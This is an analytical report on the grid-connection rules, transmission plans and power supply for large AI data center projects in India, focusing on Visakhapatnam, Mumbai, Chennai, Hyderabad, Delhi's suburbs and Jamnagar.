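|---|---|
| Faults | Ride-through of voltage and frequency disturbances and sudden phase changes |
| Swings | Repeated voltage steps of no more than 1.5% |
| Monitoring | Working telemetry before full operation, yearly power quality measurements and checks of the site's computer model every five years |
| Enforcement | A report from the user within three days of non-compliance, with possible disconnection and penalties |

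These details come from SolarQuarter's *CEA Proposes New 2026 Grid Connectivity Technical Standards For Power Sector Entities* (2026) and Energetica India's *CEA Proposes New Grid Connectivity Rules to Support Renewable Energy Expansion* (2026). Energetica India mentions limits on how fast generators may change their output, but no equivalent for consumers. The voltage limit is a weak substitute, because a campus on a strong 400 kV network could probably change its demand by hundreds of megawatts without changing the voltage by 1.5%.

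The 50 MW threshold could matter even more. The 60 data centers that disconnected in Virginia in 2024 averaged 25 MW each, so a similar rule might not have covered many of them. The draft would also preserve approvals under the old standards, which may let existing sites keep their present settings. PJM, by contrast, wants to work with existing sites on changing theirs (PJM, 2026).

The comment period closed on 2 September, and the standards were still a draft six days later, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *CEA Releases Draft Technical Standards for Connectivity to the Grid Regulations, 2026* (2026). India at least has a chance to finish its rules before most of the capacity opens. That would help because settings are much easier to specify in a purchase order than to change in a running data center.

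Pillai says India's regulations do not suit single loads above 200–300 MW. He proposes that AI campuses be monitored in real time and be required to give the grid operator at least an hour's notice before a large computing job. Data center companies' requests to Goyal in September were mostly about the reliability of their own power supply.

### Remedies and their limits

A battery can keep a campus's load on the grid nearly constant by charging when the chips slow down and discharging when they speed up. If a campus spends equal time at 100 MW and 500 MW, a 200 MW battery can hold its grid demand at 300 MW. Pillai recommends at least 200 MWh of storage with a response time under a tenth of a second. At $125 per kWh, that would cost about $25 million, a tiny part of the campus's price.

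The battery's power rating matters more here than its stored energy, since 30 seconds at 200 MW uses less than 2 MWh. But constant cycling wears batteries out, and batteries kept full for emergencies have less room to absorb swings. A battery also does not help with ride-through if its controls disconnect the site at the first dip.

A static synchronous compensator (STATCOM) steadies voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work but is needed to maintain voltage. It can limit flicker and the voltage jump after a trip. An ordinary STATCOM cannot smooth the swings in real power that disturb frequency. Versions with built-in storage can, but the campus above would need four of them at the typical American size Pillai gives, which is 115 MVA split equally between steadying voltage and smoothing real power.

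Data centers could relieve the grid after sunset by pausing training, which is easier to interrupt than services people are using. Pillai gives a reliability requirement of 99.9% for training, which allows almost nine hours of outage a year, and 99.999% for answering users, which allows about five minutes. But idle chips are expensive. CareEdge's figures imply about $12 billion of computers per GW. Over an assumed five-year life, that is $270,000 per GW for each hour, roughly four times the cost of the electricity saved at 6.5 cents per kWh.

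Stopping 1 GW for five hours every night would therefore waste about $500 million of computing a year. Stopping it for only the 50 worst hours of the year would waste about $14 million, which a discom might reasonably offer to pay. Scheduling does not remove the swings within a training job. Sites would also have to reduce their load gradually to avoid the sudden drop that operators fear.

Officials are considering data center sites away from large cities and closer to renewable power, Energetica India reports. This would relieve crowded urban lines, and spreading the sites out would reduce the number that a single fault could disconnect. Putting several gigawatts of data centers beside one solar park would increase the risk of losing many at once, especially in areas where the solar plants themselves have failed to ride through faults.

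New renewable plants may make those areas more stable. A separate draft, the Central Electricity Authority's *Technical Standards for Construction of Electric Plants and Electric Lines* (2026), would require "grid-forming" controls on at least 15% of the inverters at plants opening after 1 July 2027. These controls help hold voltage and frequency steady instead of just following the grid. New ground-mounted solar farms and onshore wind farms would also need two hours of storage for at least 10% of their capacity. Neither requirement would apply to the plants already running in Rajasthan and Gujarat.

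## What is planned at Visakhapatnam, and can its power network be built in time?

Google's $15 billion hub is the only large data center project at Visakhapatnam that is clearly under construction. Its first phase could probably draw power from the existing grid and new local lines in 2028. Later phases and rival projects will depend on a large interstate substation at Pendurthi, on the edge of the city. The substation is due in January 2029 and could easily open a year late. Andhra Pradesh also plans a network for 15 GW of data centers by 2034, but most of the companies it would serve have not started building.

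### Which projects are real so far

Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* describes a campus "capable of gigawatt-scale compute capacity", which suggests that the gigawatt is IT load. Google does not disclose each site's capacity, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). The state's figure is 1 GW, while Deccan Chronicle's *Vizag Data Centre Draws Scrutiny Over Environmental Concerns* gives about 2.5 GW for the three sites together. Even 1 GW of IT load would need 1.4 GW of power at a PUE of 1.4. That is close to the whole city's summer peak demand, which Peoples Democracy (2026), a Communist Party weekly, puts at around 1.5 GW.

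AdaniConneX, the Adani Group's data center venture, is developing campuses with Google at Tarluvada and Mudasarlova (The New Indian Express, *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption*, 2026). The third site is at Rambilli, down the coast. In April 2026, The Ken described ten trucks and four levelling machines at work on the hills at Tarluvada (*Google, Meta are building huge data centres in Vizag*, 2026). Chief Minister N. Chandrababu Naidu laid the foundation stone on 28 April (South First, *Chief Minister Chandrababu Naidu lays foundation for $15 billion AI cloud hub*, 2026). In October, excavators were still clearing forest and farmland (The New Indian Express, *Google faces backlash against India data centre*, 2026). The state had registered 425 acres in the names of two companies only in September, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy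 (2026).

Naidu says the data center will be complete by 15 August 2028 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Google's schedule is slower. Alexander Smith, who heads its infrastructure and energy work in the region, said in August 2026 that the first phase would be running by the end of 2028 and all phases within five years, according to a summary of the interview (Deshmukh, 2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*). So the full gigawatt is unlikely before about 2031. Naidu's date would be tight even for the first phase, since it falls less than 28 months after the foundation stone was laid. Axis Capital gives a range of 28 to 36 months for building a data center in India.

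In November 2025 Reliance Industries agreed to build a 1 GW AI data center in Andhra Pradesh, according to The Week's *RIL to set up 1 GW AI Data Centre* (2025). Soon afterwards Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance, the Canadian investor Brookfield and the American data center company Digital Realty, announced it would spend $11 billion on 1 GW at Visakhapatnam by 2030 (Construction World's *Digital Connexion To Invest USD 11 Billion In Vizag AI Data Centres*). The two announcements probably describe the same 1 GW of capacity, which a list of proposals could easily count twice.

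| Project | Stated capacity | Stage in early December 2026 | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with AdaniConneX | 1 GW (state figure) | Under construction | First phase in 2028, the rest by about 2031 |
| Digital Connexion (Reliance, Brookfield, Digital Realty) | 1 GW | Announced, with a signed agreement between Reliance and the state | By 2030 |
| AI data center at Amanam | Not stated | State approval in August 2026 | Not stated |
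| Meta, Tata Consultancy Services' HyperVault, CtrlS, GMR and others | Part of the state's totals | Proposals | Not stated |

The Amanam project would cost 314 billion rupees ($3.5 billion), according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). That would pay for about 230 MW at the cost per gigawatt of Google's hub, or nearly 600 MW at CareEdge's rate if tenants bring their own computers.

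The state's totals are much larger than what is under construction. The Ken reported in April that the state had promised companies a combined 5 GW at Visakhapatnam, which had almost no data centers six months earlier. The state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, wants 6 GW across Andhra Pradesh within five years, about twice what Axis expects in all of India by mid-2030. Companies have committed to roughly half of the 6 GW, according to TeckNexus' *India AI data city*. In November Naidu spoke of projects totaling 4.6 GW and counted 32.5 trillion rupees ($361 billion) of investment proposals since June 2024, but companies had yet to sign agreements for nearly a third of that investment.

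### Why companies chose the city

Visakhapatnam is a port of about two million people on the Bay of Bengal, and the state is promoting it as a landing point for undersea cables to Singapore, according to Arab News' *India plans AI ‘data city’ on staggering scale* (2026). Google is laying cables to connect the hub directly with Singapore, Australia, West Asia and Europe, Deshmukh reports. Bharti Airtel, an Indian telecom company, is investing in a cable landing site at Rambilli. The central government's tax holiday favors data centers that serve customers abroad, which makes these links more important.

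The state has also committed 220 billion rupees ($2.4 billion) of incentives to the Google–Adani project, Deccan Chronicle reports. That is about 16% of what Google has pledged to spend. Lokesh has offered major investors land at one US cent per acre, or $6 for 600 acres. The state cabinet approved a distribution license that lets Google buy its own power, according to Power Peak Digest's *Power Sector News Roundup for April 13, 2026* (2026). Officials have promised to coordinate permits through a single office and to provide reliable power and water, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*.

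The state's projections make the incentives look expensive. When the state approved the project at $10 billion, it estimated, based partly on Google's analysis, that the cluster would add about 105 billion rupees a year to the state's economy from 2028 through 2032, or 526 billion rupees in total. To recover the 220 billion rupees of incentives in that time, the state would have to collect 42% of the extra output in taxes and fees, far more than any Indian state does. The larger investment now planned should add more output, and the state may pay out the incentives slowly. But the policy probably pays off only if the hub runs for decades or attracts other companies that need less help.

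### A network for 15 GW

The state published its plan for supplying power to all these projects on 10 June 2026, six weeks after work on Google's hub formally began. APTransco, the state transmission company, counts 16 large projects with about 9.1 GW of IT load and expects them to need nearly 15 GW by FY37, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand*.

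The 15 GW looks high even if companies build all 16 projects. It is 1.65 times the IT load, and at a PUE of 1.4 the sites would draw at most 12.7 GW. *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Srikanth, 2026) attributes the difference to "secondary infrastructure requirements and international operational standards", which may mean the total includes reserve capacity the sites would rarely use. Cooling could also account for some of it, because Google has chosen air cooling to save water, and air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

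Still, 15 GW would be about ten times Visakhapatnam's present peak demand and would at least double the state's. Deloitte estimates that 2–3 GW of data centers would add up to 20% to a host state's peak, which implies that the host state with the lowest peak, probably Andhra Pradesh, has a peak of 10–15 GW. A network that took decades to grow would have to double in about ten years, with nearly all of the new load in one corner of the state.

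APTransco's design has three voltage levels. Lines at 765 kV would bring bulk power into the region, 400 kV lines would carry it between substations around the city, and 220 kV lines would deliver it to the campuses. The main substations are at Pendurthi, Maradam, Achyutapuram, Palasa, Padmanabham and Makavaripalem. A cluster of data centers at Rambilli would get its own 400/220 kV substation and dedicated lines, and the state proposes similar works at Tarluvada, Mudasarlova, Polepalli and Chinnipalem. The network would be able to carry more than 15 GW by 2034, at least two years before APTransco expects that much demand.

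K. Vijayanand, the state's senior energy official, calls this approach "Infrastructure First". The state could build far more capacity than it needs. If only Google and Digital Connexion go ahead, with 1 GW of IT load each, they will need about 2.8 GW, less than a fifth of what the network could carry. The plan is phased, so APTransco can limit the waste by ordering the later phases only after more developers start construction.

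### A substation designed for hydrogen

The largest part of the network already under contract was originally planned to supply plants near Visakhapatnam that would make hydrogen and ammonia with renewable power. The National Committee on Transmission recommended the interstate scheme in August 2025, at a cost of about 84 billion rupees ($930 million). The scheme includes a 765/400 kV substation at Pendurthi, another at Khammam in Telangana, and about 650 km of 765 kV lines. Adani Energy Solutions won the contract in July 2026 and says the scheme will serve about 4,500 MW of hydrogen and ammonia demand and also support data centers around Pendurthi (Adani Energy Solutions, 2026). The Adani Group has a stake in both the substation and Google's campuses, so it has an extra reason to finish on time.

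Pendurthi could probably supply Google's hub and the first hydrogen plants, but not a second hub. It will have four transformers of 1,500 MVA each, and could carry about 4,275 MW with one out of service. NTPC Green Energy, the renewables arm of the state-owned generator NTPC, has asked for 2,500 MW of GNA for the hydrogen plants from September 2028, according to Projects Today (2025). That leaves about 1,800 MW, which is more than the 1,400 MW Google's full hub might need. The site has room for two more transformers, which would raise its limit to about 7,100 MW. Older substations would also carry some of the load, so the limit for the area is somewhat higher.

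The hydrogen plants may never open. A similar scheme at Kandla in Gujarat stalled for lack of firm applications from hydrogen companies. At Visakhapatnam, data centers could use the capacity instead, which makes Pendurthi a much safer investment. The Ken's headline claims that "Nobody told the power grid" about the data centers. Planners did design the scheme for hydrogen, but it may provide nearly what the data centers need.

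However, the Adani contract does not include the connection from the Pendurthi substation to the campuses, which APTransco or the data center companies must build. The Central Electricity Authority's *Minutes of the 41st Meeting of National Committee on Transmission (NCT)* (2026) shows that the scheme only reserves space for a 220 kV switchyard, with ten transformers and sixteen outgoing lines, and for twelve more 400 kV lines. At first, Pendurthi will feed the local grid through an existing 400 kV line between Kalpakka and Maradam, which the contractor will divert into the new substation.

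The scheme does include a STATCOM at Pendurthi, to steady the voltage, and space for a second one.

### Will the lines be ready?

The table compares the main grid works with the data center openings. The dates for the local substations are estimates. They add 36 months, the national committee's standard for a new 400 kV substation, to the date of the June announcement. APTransco doesn't have to follow that standard and might build faster.

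| Grid works | Stage | Completion | Compared with the data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achyutapuram 400/220 kV substation | Awaiting inauguration in June 2026 | 2026 | About two years before Google's first phase |
| Pendurthi substation and 765 kV lines | Contract awarded in July 2026 | January 2029 | Five months after Naidu's date for Google, but before the later phases |
| New substations for Rambilli and the other clusters | Proposed in June 2026 | Mid-2029 at the earliest | About ten months after Naidu's date |
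| Statewide lines for renewable power | Central approval in October 2026 | FY30 | After Google's first phase, around the time of Digital Connexion's |
| Full 15 GW network | Planned | 2034 | About three years after Google's last phase |

Achyutapuram is the most useful of these in the short term because it is close to Rambilli. Telangana Today (2026) listed the 8.75-billion-rupee ($97 million) substation among projects lined up for inauguration. APTransco aimed to complete 35 billion rupees of works by December, according to *Fast-track 24 power projects in Andhra Pradesh* (Srikanth, 2026).

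Tarluvada, where the earthworks are furthest along, is on the other side of the city. Its first halls would need a temporary or permanent 220 kV supply from an older substation. Such a line takes about 24 months, so the builders would have had to order it by August 2026 to meet Naidu's date, or by the end of 2026 to meet Google's. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that Google has said it will pay for dedicated transmission. This removes one common cause of delay but doesn't speed up land access or construction.

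The first phase will probably be small enough for this to work. If it is a third of the hub, it will draw at most about 470 MW, and less until its halls are full of computers. But 470 MW is nearly a third of the city's present peak demand, so the older lines may have little capacity left for other users.

The January 2029 date for Pendurthi is optimistic. The contract allows 30 months, six fewer than the national committee's standard for such works. On that standard, the scheme would finish in July 2029. Most late interstate projects in CTUIL's review needed 12 to 18 extra months. With a delay of that length past its contract date, the scheme would finish between January and July 2030.

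Google could cope with such a delay by opening its later phases more slowly. Digital Connexion is at greater risk, because it has promised a full gigawatt by 2030 and the first 1,800 MW of spare capacity at Pendurthi may go to Google. Its partner Reliance is developing a campus near Bhogapuram and Polipalli, northeast of the city. Polipalli is probably the "Polepalli" for which the state has proposed a new substation. APTransco would have to start on that substation by early 2027 to finish by early 2030, assuming no delays.

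### Where the electricity would come from

Andhra Pradesh could eventually generate enough electricity over a year to supply all 16 projects, but it would need far more solar and wind power and would still struggle to supply them at night. If their demand peaks at 12.7 GW and averages 70% of that, the data centers would use about 78 TWh a year. According to South First's *Andhra minister Nara Lokesh claims misinformation campaign against data centres*, the state requires them to get at least 70% of their electricity from green sources. That would be at least 55 TWh a year.

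Andhra Pradesh had only about 6 GW of ground-mounted solar in late 2025, judging by Naidu's remark that Reliance's planned 6 GW project would double it. That much solar produces roughly 10 TWh a year. But the state's clean energy policy targets 78.5 GW of solar and 35 GW of wind, according to CSTEP's *Transmission Planning Study for Andhra Pradesh*. Meeting the solar target alone would produce about 126 TWh a year.

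Reliance's plan shows that storage is missing. Its 6 GW of solar panels is about what a constant 1 GW load needs, by the earlier estimate, but only with 14 GWh of batteries to cover the night. The 16 projects together would use about 125 GWh between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. The state is targeting 25 GWh of batteries and 22 GW of pumped storage. The pumped storage would hold about 132 GWh if the plants could run for six hours, the average in the CEA's national plan. On a windless night, the data centers would therefore use four-fifths of all the storage the state hopes to build.

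Much of the renewable power would also have to travel several hundred kilometers to reach Visakhapatnam. Lokesh expects it to come from Rayalaseema, the dry inland region in the southwest of the state. CSTEP, an Indian research institute, warns that building so much renewable capacity could overload transmission corridors and force operators to cut plants' output. In October, the central government approved 274 billion rupees ($3 billion) of new lines and substations to carry more renewable power in the state, with completion due in FY30, according to Andhrajyothy.

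Until then, Google's first phase will probably rely on coal after dark, from plants in Andhra Pradesh or elsewhere on the national grid. The coal plants near the city already have customers, and Pendurthi's 765 kV lines will make it easier to import power from Telangana and from Odisha, a coal-producing state to the northeast. Google also plans to pay for batteries with the local discom, and these could reduce the strain on hot evenings if they are large enough.

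Nuclear power could eventually supply much of the night-time load. TeckNexus reports that the central government has approved in principle six 1.2 GW reactors at Kovvada, up the coast. At full power, they would provide 7.2 GW, about four-fifths of the data centers' average demand. But reactors take many years to build, and these have only preliminary approval, so they are very unlikely to be running by 2031, when Google expects to finish its hub.

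## Which other states and sites are drawing projects?

Mumbai and neighboring Navi Mumbai have about as much data center capacity as the rest of India combined. Their main constraint is the power lines into the city, and the largest new links are unlikely to open before about 2030. Chennai, Hyderabad and Delhi's suburbs have many proposed projects but much less operating capacity. The most advanced large site outside the big cities is Jamnagar, on Gujarat's coast, where Reliance plans to open its first 120 MW by the end of 2026. A 3.6 GW grid expansion there could supply data centers, but planners designed it for industrial customers, mainly Reliance.

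### How the locations compare

India has around 270 data centers, according to The Star's *India's data centre boom is straining its power grid*. More than two-thirds are in five urban areas: Mumbai (61), Hyderabad (33), Delhi and its suburbs (31), Bengaluru (31) and Chennai (30).

Capacity is even more concentrated. Mumbai, Navi Mumbai and Chennai had 1,095 MW in 2025, which left only about 400 MW for everywhere else.

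| Location | Operating | Announced or under construction | Power position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai and Navi Mumbai | 790 MW (2025) | 700 MW by FY28 | Key lines may be heavily loaded within two years |
| Chennai | 305 MW (2025) | 2,970 MW, most of it by FY28 | Unclear which new substations would supply it |
| Hyderabad | 33 sites | 1,500 MW at Shadnagar by FY32 | Planners have designed transmission for Shadnagar |
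| Delhi and its suburbs | 31 sites | 270 MW at Greater Noida by FY32 | New lines from Rajasthan to Noida in about 2030 |
| Jamnagar | First 120 MW not yet open in June 2026 | 120 MW by the end of 2026, 168 MW for Meta by mid-2028 | 3.6 GW grid expansion, due in October 2026 |

The upcoming figures for the first four rows come from a list that India's Ministry of Power gave Parliament in February 2025. The list doesn't show which projects developers have started building and has no entries for Bengaluru or Jamnagar.

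The ministry's figure for Chennai also conflicts with Crisil's forecast, which puts three-quarters of new capacity in Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad. That would leave about 1.5 GW by March 2030 for Chennai and every other location combined, half of what the ministry listed for Chennai alone.

State incentives do little to explain the differences. Fifteen states on the ministry's list have data center policies, including Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Telangana, Gujarat, Uttar Pradesh and Haryana. The policies typically offer tax exemptions and a single office for permits, and several states also cut charges for renewable power. Tamil Nadu offers discounted electricity and capital subsidies, according to The Star, as does Andhra Pradesh. When most competing states offer similar terms, a developer's choice is more likely to depend on land, customers and how soon the site can get power.

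### Mumbai's lines are the bottleneck

The Star reports that Mumbai's data centers share a grid with 20 million other users and could consume a third of the electricity produced in the city by 2030. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible.

Nationally, data centers draw about 68% of their installed capacity, so the 790 MW in and around Mumbai would draw about 540 MW on average. Twenty million people using electricity at India's average rate would draw about 2.7 GW. Data centers would account for about 17% of the combined total today. Adding the 700 MW on the power ministry's list would raise their share to 27%, and they would reach a third at nearly 2 GW of capacity. Because Mumbai also imports power, data center demand would equal a larger share of the electricity produced in the city.

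New power stations elsewhere help Mumbai only if transmission lines can carry their output into the city. Mumbai has sea on three sides, so new overhead lines must cross crowded and expensive land. The existing lines from Padghe are a concern, and the proposed sensors would help only in favorable weather.

Two larger projects would bring more power toward Mumbai. The first, a 6 GW HVDC link from Barmer to Murbad, cannot open before April 2030. The second, a set of lines for 14 GW of renewable projects in Gujarat, would run toward Nasik and Pune. A new substation at Alephata, north of Pune, would connect those lines to the existing 765 kV line between Pune and Padghe, so some of the power could continue to Mumbai.

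The Alephata part was still out to bid in July 2026. The Central Electricity Authority said its estimated cost had risen by 24% to 34 billion rupees ($380 million), partly because of the detour around the radio telescope. The plans reserve space for two 6 GW HVDC terminals, one at Alephata and one at Kalyanpur on the Gujarat coast, so planners may be considering a direct link between the two.

Both projects end outside Mumbai, so the city would still need substations and lines to distribute the power. The national committee's standard timeline for building a new high-voltage substation in a city is 42 to 48 months, so one started now would open in the second half of 2030.

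These limits make power stations inside the city unusually valuable. Closing a 500 MW coal plant there would add about as much load to the incoming lines as opening 500 MW of data centers. If Mumbai's data centers keep growing before the new links open, officials will find it harder to retire coal plants such as Tata Power's at Trombay, even when the rest of India has power to spare.

Most of Mumbai's data centers are small. The average is 13 MW (790 MW across 61 sites), although the two counts may not cover exactly the same area. A site that size is well below the 50 MW minimum for a direct connection to the interstate grid, so it depends on the city's own network. It would also be exempt from the CEA's draft ride-through rules, which have the same threshold. Mumbai has about as many sites as the number that disconnected at once in Virginia in 2024.

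Prospective customers want much larger sites. Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian operator Yotta, said in a company statement that inquiries had risen sharply since March 2026, The Star reports. He thinks companies are hedging against geopolitical risks. They were asking for 200 to 500 MW each, or 15 to 40 times Mumbai's average. Gupta has an interest in reporting strong demand, and the inquiries may not lead to contracts. But very few plots in Mumbai could take a project of that size, and the lines into the city could not supply many such projects.

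### Chennai and Hyderabad have plans but few firm dates

The ministry's list of upcoming projects for Chennai looks unrealistic. Thirteen of the 17 projects, totaling 2,565 MW, were supposed to need power by FY28, which ends in 16 months. With the 305 MW already operating in 2025, they would give Chennai almost 2.9 GW, more than ICRA expects for the whole country by then.

A new 400 kV substation takes about 36 months, so construction of one opening by March 2028 would have had to start by March 2025, the month after the ministry published the list. The ministry said that planners had designed transmission for data centers at Navi Mumbai and Shadnagar, but it did not mention Chennai, which had more than half of the listed demand. Tamil Nadu's own transmission company may be planning the work, or many of the sites may be near substations with spare capacity.

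Chennai's largest project is a 430 MW site whose developer the ministry does not name. It would need about 450 MVA of transformer capacity, which two of the usual 500 MVA units could supply even if one failed. That is a modest substation, but the 13 sites due by FY28 would together need at least seven such units, plus lines to feed them.

The largest project listed for Hyderabad is a 1,500 MW site at Shadnagar, south of the city, by FY32. It would need almost four times the capacity that was operating in 2025 in all of India outside Mumbai, Navi Mumbai and Chennai. Supplying it would take five 500 MVA transformers, including one spare.

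Shadnagar is in a better position than Chennai because it has more time and a transmission plan. But the 430 MW and 1,500 MW figures are only what the projects would require. Utilities may not have agreed to supply that much, and developers often ask for more than they use.

A site of that size would also test the local network. At full power, Shadnagar would draw three times the half-gigawatt surge that worries the head of one of Telangana's electricity distribution companies.

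Smaller projects suggest steadier growth. CapitaLand, a Singapore property company, announced four data centers in 2021, one each in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Chennai and Bengaluru. Their planned capacity totals 244 MW, and they will cost about $1 billion together. The Star reports that the company wants around 500 MW in India by the end of the decade and is considering locations around Mumbai and Hyderabad. Amazon is investing $12.7 billion in cloud data centers in the same two cities.

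### Delhi's suburbs

The ministry listed two projects, of 200 MW and 70 MW, in Greater Noida, a planned city southeast of Delhi. It dated both FY32, but its total for FY28 is correct only if it includes them.

The later date fits the grid plans better. In June 2026 the power ministry approved Bikaner-V, the disputed 6 GW substation in Rajasthan. Its lines will end at several state substations, including one in Noida, beside Greater Noida, according to the Central Electricity Authority. Construction is scheduled to take 36 months, so with six months for bidding, the scheme would open at the end of 2029. It is unclear how much of the 6 GW will reach Noida, and most of it will probably be daytime solar power.

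In July the NCT also recommended STATCOMs and other equipment, at a cost of 44 billion rupees ($490 million), to correct voltages that have been too high or too low across the northern grid. Two of the planned STATCOM sites, Jhatikara and Mandola, are on the edges of Delhi. The same equipment could limit the voltage jump if a group of data centers disconnected.

### What Reliance is building at Jamnagar

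Reliance, India's largest private company, runs a huge oil refinery complex at Jamnagar. In June 2026 its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, told shareholders that the company would open the first 120 MW of its AI infrastructure there by the end of the year.

Reliance was already installing chips with the computing power of more than 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100 processors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Reliance AGM 2026* (2026). The full 120 MW will hold the equivalent of more than 200,000. If power use rises in proportion to computing power, the first batch needs about 45 MW.

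Meta is the site's first large outside customer. Reliance will build a 168 MW data center for Meta within two years and lease it the capacity, with an option to expand, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). The two projects appear to be separate, which would bring Reliance's announced capacity at Jamnagar to 288 MW. That is much less than the gigawatts proposed at Visakhapatnam, but the first part is much closer to opening.

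Reliance says its first 120 MW will run entirely on clean power from its projects in Kutch, a dry region across the gulf from Jamnagar. Supplying a constant 120 MW from new solar panels and batteries alone would take about 720 MW of panels and 1.7 GWh of batteries, and that much storage is almost a fifth of all the battery capacity operating in India this autumn. Wind farms would reduce the requirement, but without a lot of storage the site will use other power on many nights, even if its contracts are only for clean power.

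The same applies to Meta, which is separately backing nearly 1 GW of renewable projects with two Indian companies, CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy. If all of that were solar, it would generate about 1.6 TWh a year, slightly more than a 168 MW site running constantly would use. Meta could therefore match its annual consumption and still rely on the grid after sunset.

### What the 3.6 GW expansion is for

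The 3.6 GW scheme in the NCT's July 2026 minutes predates Meta's deal by almost three years. The NCT recommended it in August 2023 because an existing 400 kV line to Jam Khambhaliya, west of Jamnagar, could not carry more than 1,200 MW without the voltage at the far end becoming unstable.

Industrial customers had already obtained 800 MW of connections there and applied for another 1,100 MW, according to the Central Electricity Authority (2023). The state transmission company and renewable generators also wanted to use the network. The description of the scheme in the meeting minutes does not mention data centers.

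Reliance appears to be the largest customer. According to a petition to the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission, it holds 800 MW of grid access for its existing Jamnagar complex, and its solar subsidiary has 50 MW from March 2028. The commission's *Order in Petition No. 424/TL/2024* (2025) shows that Reliance had obtained or applied for another 850 MW from September 2027 and 900 MW from March 2028 at the new Jamnagar substation. The order describes Reliance as a bulk consumer but does not state what the power is for.

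| Customer | Grid access | From |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, existing complex | 800 MW | 2024–2026 |
| Reliance's solar subsidiary | 50 MW | March 2028 |
| Reliance, new Jamnagar substation | 850 MW | September 2027 |
| Reliance, new Jamnagar substation | 900 MW | March 2028 |
| EET Future, another energy company | 1,050 MW (applied for in 2023) | Not stated |
| **Total** | **3,650 MW** | |

The total is almost exactly what the expansion can supply, and Reliance accounts for 2.6 GW of it. Some of Reliance's share could go to data centers. The 1,750 MW at the new substation is about six times the capacity Reliance has announced, so the company may be planning a much bigger campus, but it could equally use the power for its refinery or new factories. Reliance had requested both amounts by January 2025, well before its agreement with Meta.

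Reliance also bid to build the grid expansion itself. Adani Energy Solutions won the September 2024 auction with a bid to charge 3.92 billion rupees ($44 million) a year, narrowly beating Power Grid Corporation. Reliance came third with 4.53 billion rupees.

The process can be slow even when customers are ready. Adani took over the project company eleven months after the power ministry's notice, whereas at Kandla it took about six months to go from notice to choosing a winner. The contract then allowed 24 months for construction, until 14 October 2026. In July 2026 the Central Electricity Authority said part of the Jamnagar substation was still under construction.

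CTUIL told the regulator that the substation would be ready for new connections by about September 2027. Reliance's first 120 MW will therefore probably use the company's existing grid access or power generated at the complex. Meta's building should open after the new connections are available, unless those connections are more than nine months late.

The expansion has two features that would suit AI data centers, although planners had other uses in mind. It includes a large STATCOM to steady the voltage. It also serves both generators and customers at the same Jamnagar substation, where renewable projects totaling 1.3 GW had obtained or applied for connections.

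Another scheme would connect 6.5 GW of wind and solar around Dwarka and Jamnagar by March 2030. If those projects ran at 25% of capacity on average, they would supply about 1.6 GW over a year, less than half of the 3.65 GW of grid access in the table.

### Why companies still choose crowded cities

Vibhuti Garg of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a clean energy think tank, told The Star that companies chose the five main hubs for their undersea cables and skilled workers. Cables can explain the choice of Mumbai and Chennai, which are on the coast, but customers and staff probably matter more in Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Delhi, which are hundreds of kilometers inland.

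Data center sites in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai and Chennai average about 12 MW, compared with just over 2 MW elsewhere, although the site and capacity counts come from different sources. This difference suggests that the largest operators, which serve customers in many countries, prefer the coast. Inland sites are more likely to serve local businesses.

Distance also affects response time. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fiber, so a site 150 km from its users adds at least 1.5 milliseconds to each round trip, and a site 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds. Banks and stock traders may care about even the smaller delay, but most chatbot users would not notice the larger one. The delay hardly matters for AI training, because the work happens inside one site.

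Surajit Chatterjee, CapitaLand's head of data centers in India, told The Star he expects a similar split, with cities keeping cloud services, finance and other work that needs quick responses, and AI training moving to larger plots in nearby areas with good fiber connections. Garg says there is "a lot of discussion" about putting new data centers 100 to 200 km away.

Building a campus far from a city might relieve the city's power supply less than the distance suggests. A campus 150 km from Mumbai could avoid the crowded lines into the city and stay close to its cables and engineers. But it would still compete with the city for power if it connected at Padghe or another substation that feeds Mumbai.

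### What would move sites closer to solar and wind

NeevCloud, an Indian company that rents out AI computing, has chosen sites in Indore and Raipur in central India. Its founder, Narendra Sen, told The Star that both cities have suitable land and a low earthquake risk, and that renewable power from nearby states costs 30% less than local grid power. He also said that construction is faster outside the big cities. Sen is promoting his own sites and their size is unclear, so they are weak evidence of a wider shift.

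The time saved may be worth more than the cheaper electricity. At 6.5 cents per kWh and a load factor of 70%, a 1 GW campus would spend about $400 million a year on power, and a 30% discount would save $120 million. The buildings and power equipment would cost about $6 billion at CareEdge's rate. If they stood idle for a year, financing them at 10% would cost $600 million, five times the annual saving on electricity. A developer should therefore accept more expensive power if it arrives even three months sooner.

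This helps explain why sunny, windy areas have not attracted more data centers. They often have plenty of generation but lack the lines to supply a large customer reliably at night. The Star cites IEEFA research showing that India had completed only 42% of its target of 15,253 circuit-kilometers of new transmission lines (each circuit on a line counts separately). Interstate lines made up about half of the completed total.

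Transmission costs are a weaker reason to move than transmission delays. The two parts of the Gujarat scheme that run to Nasik and Alephata would cost 73 billion rupees ($810 million) for 14 GW of renewable projects, or about $58 million per GW. Even if the whole route cost ten times as much, it would be a small fraction of the $18 billion needed to build and equip 1 GW of data centers. But a site near the generators may not have to wait for a line to be built across hundreds of kilometers of other people's land.

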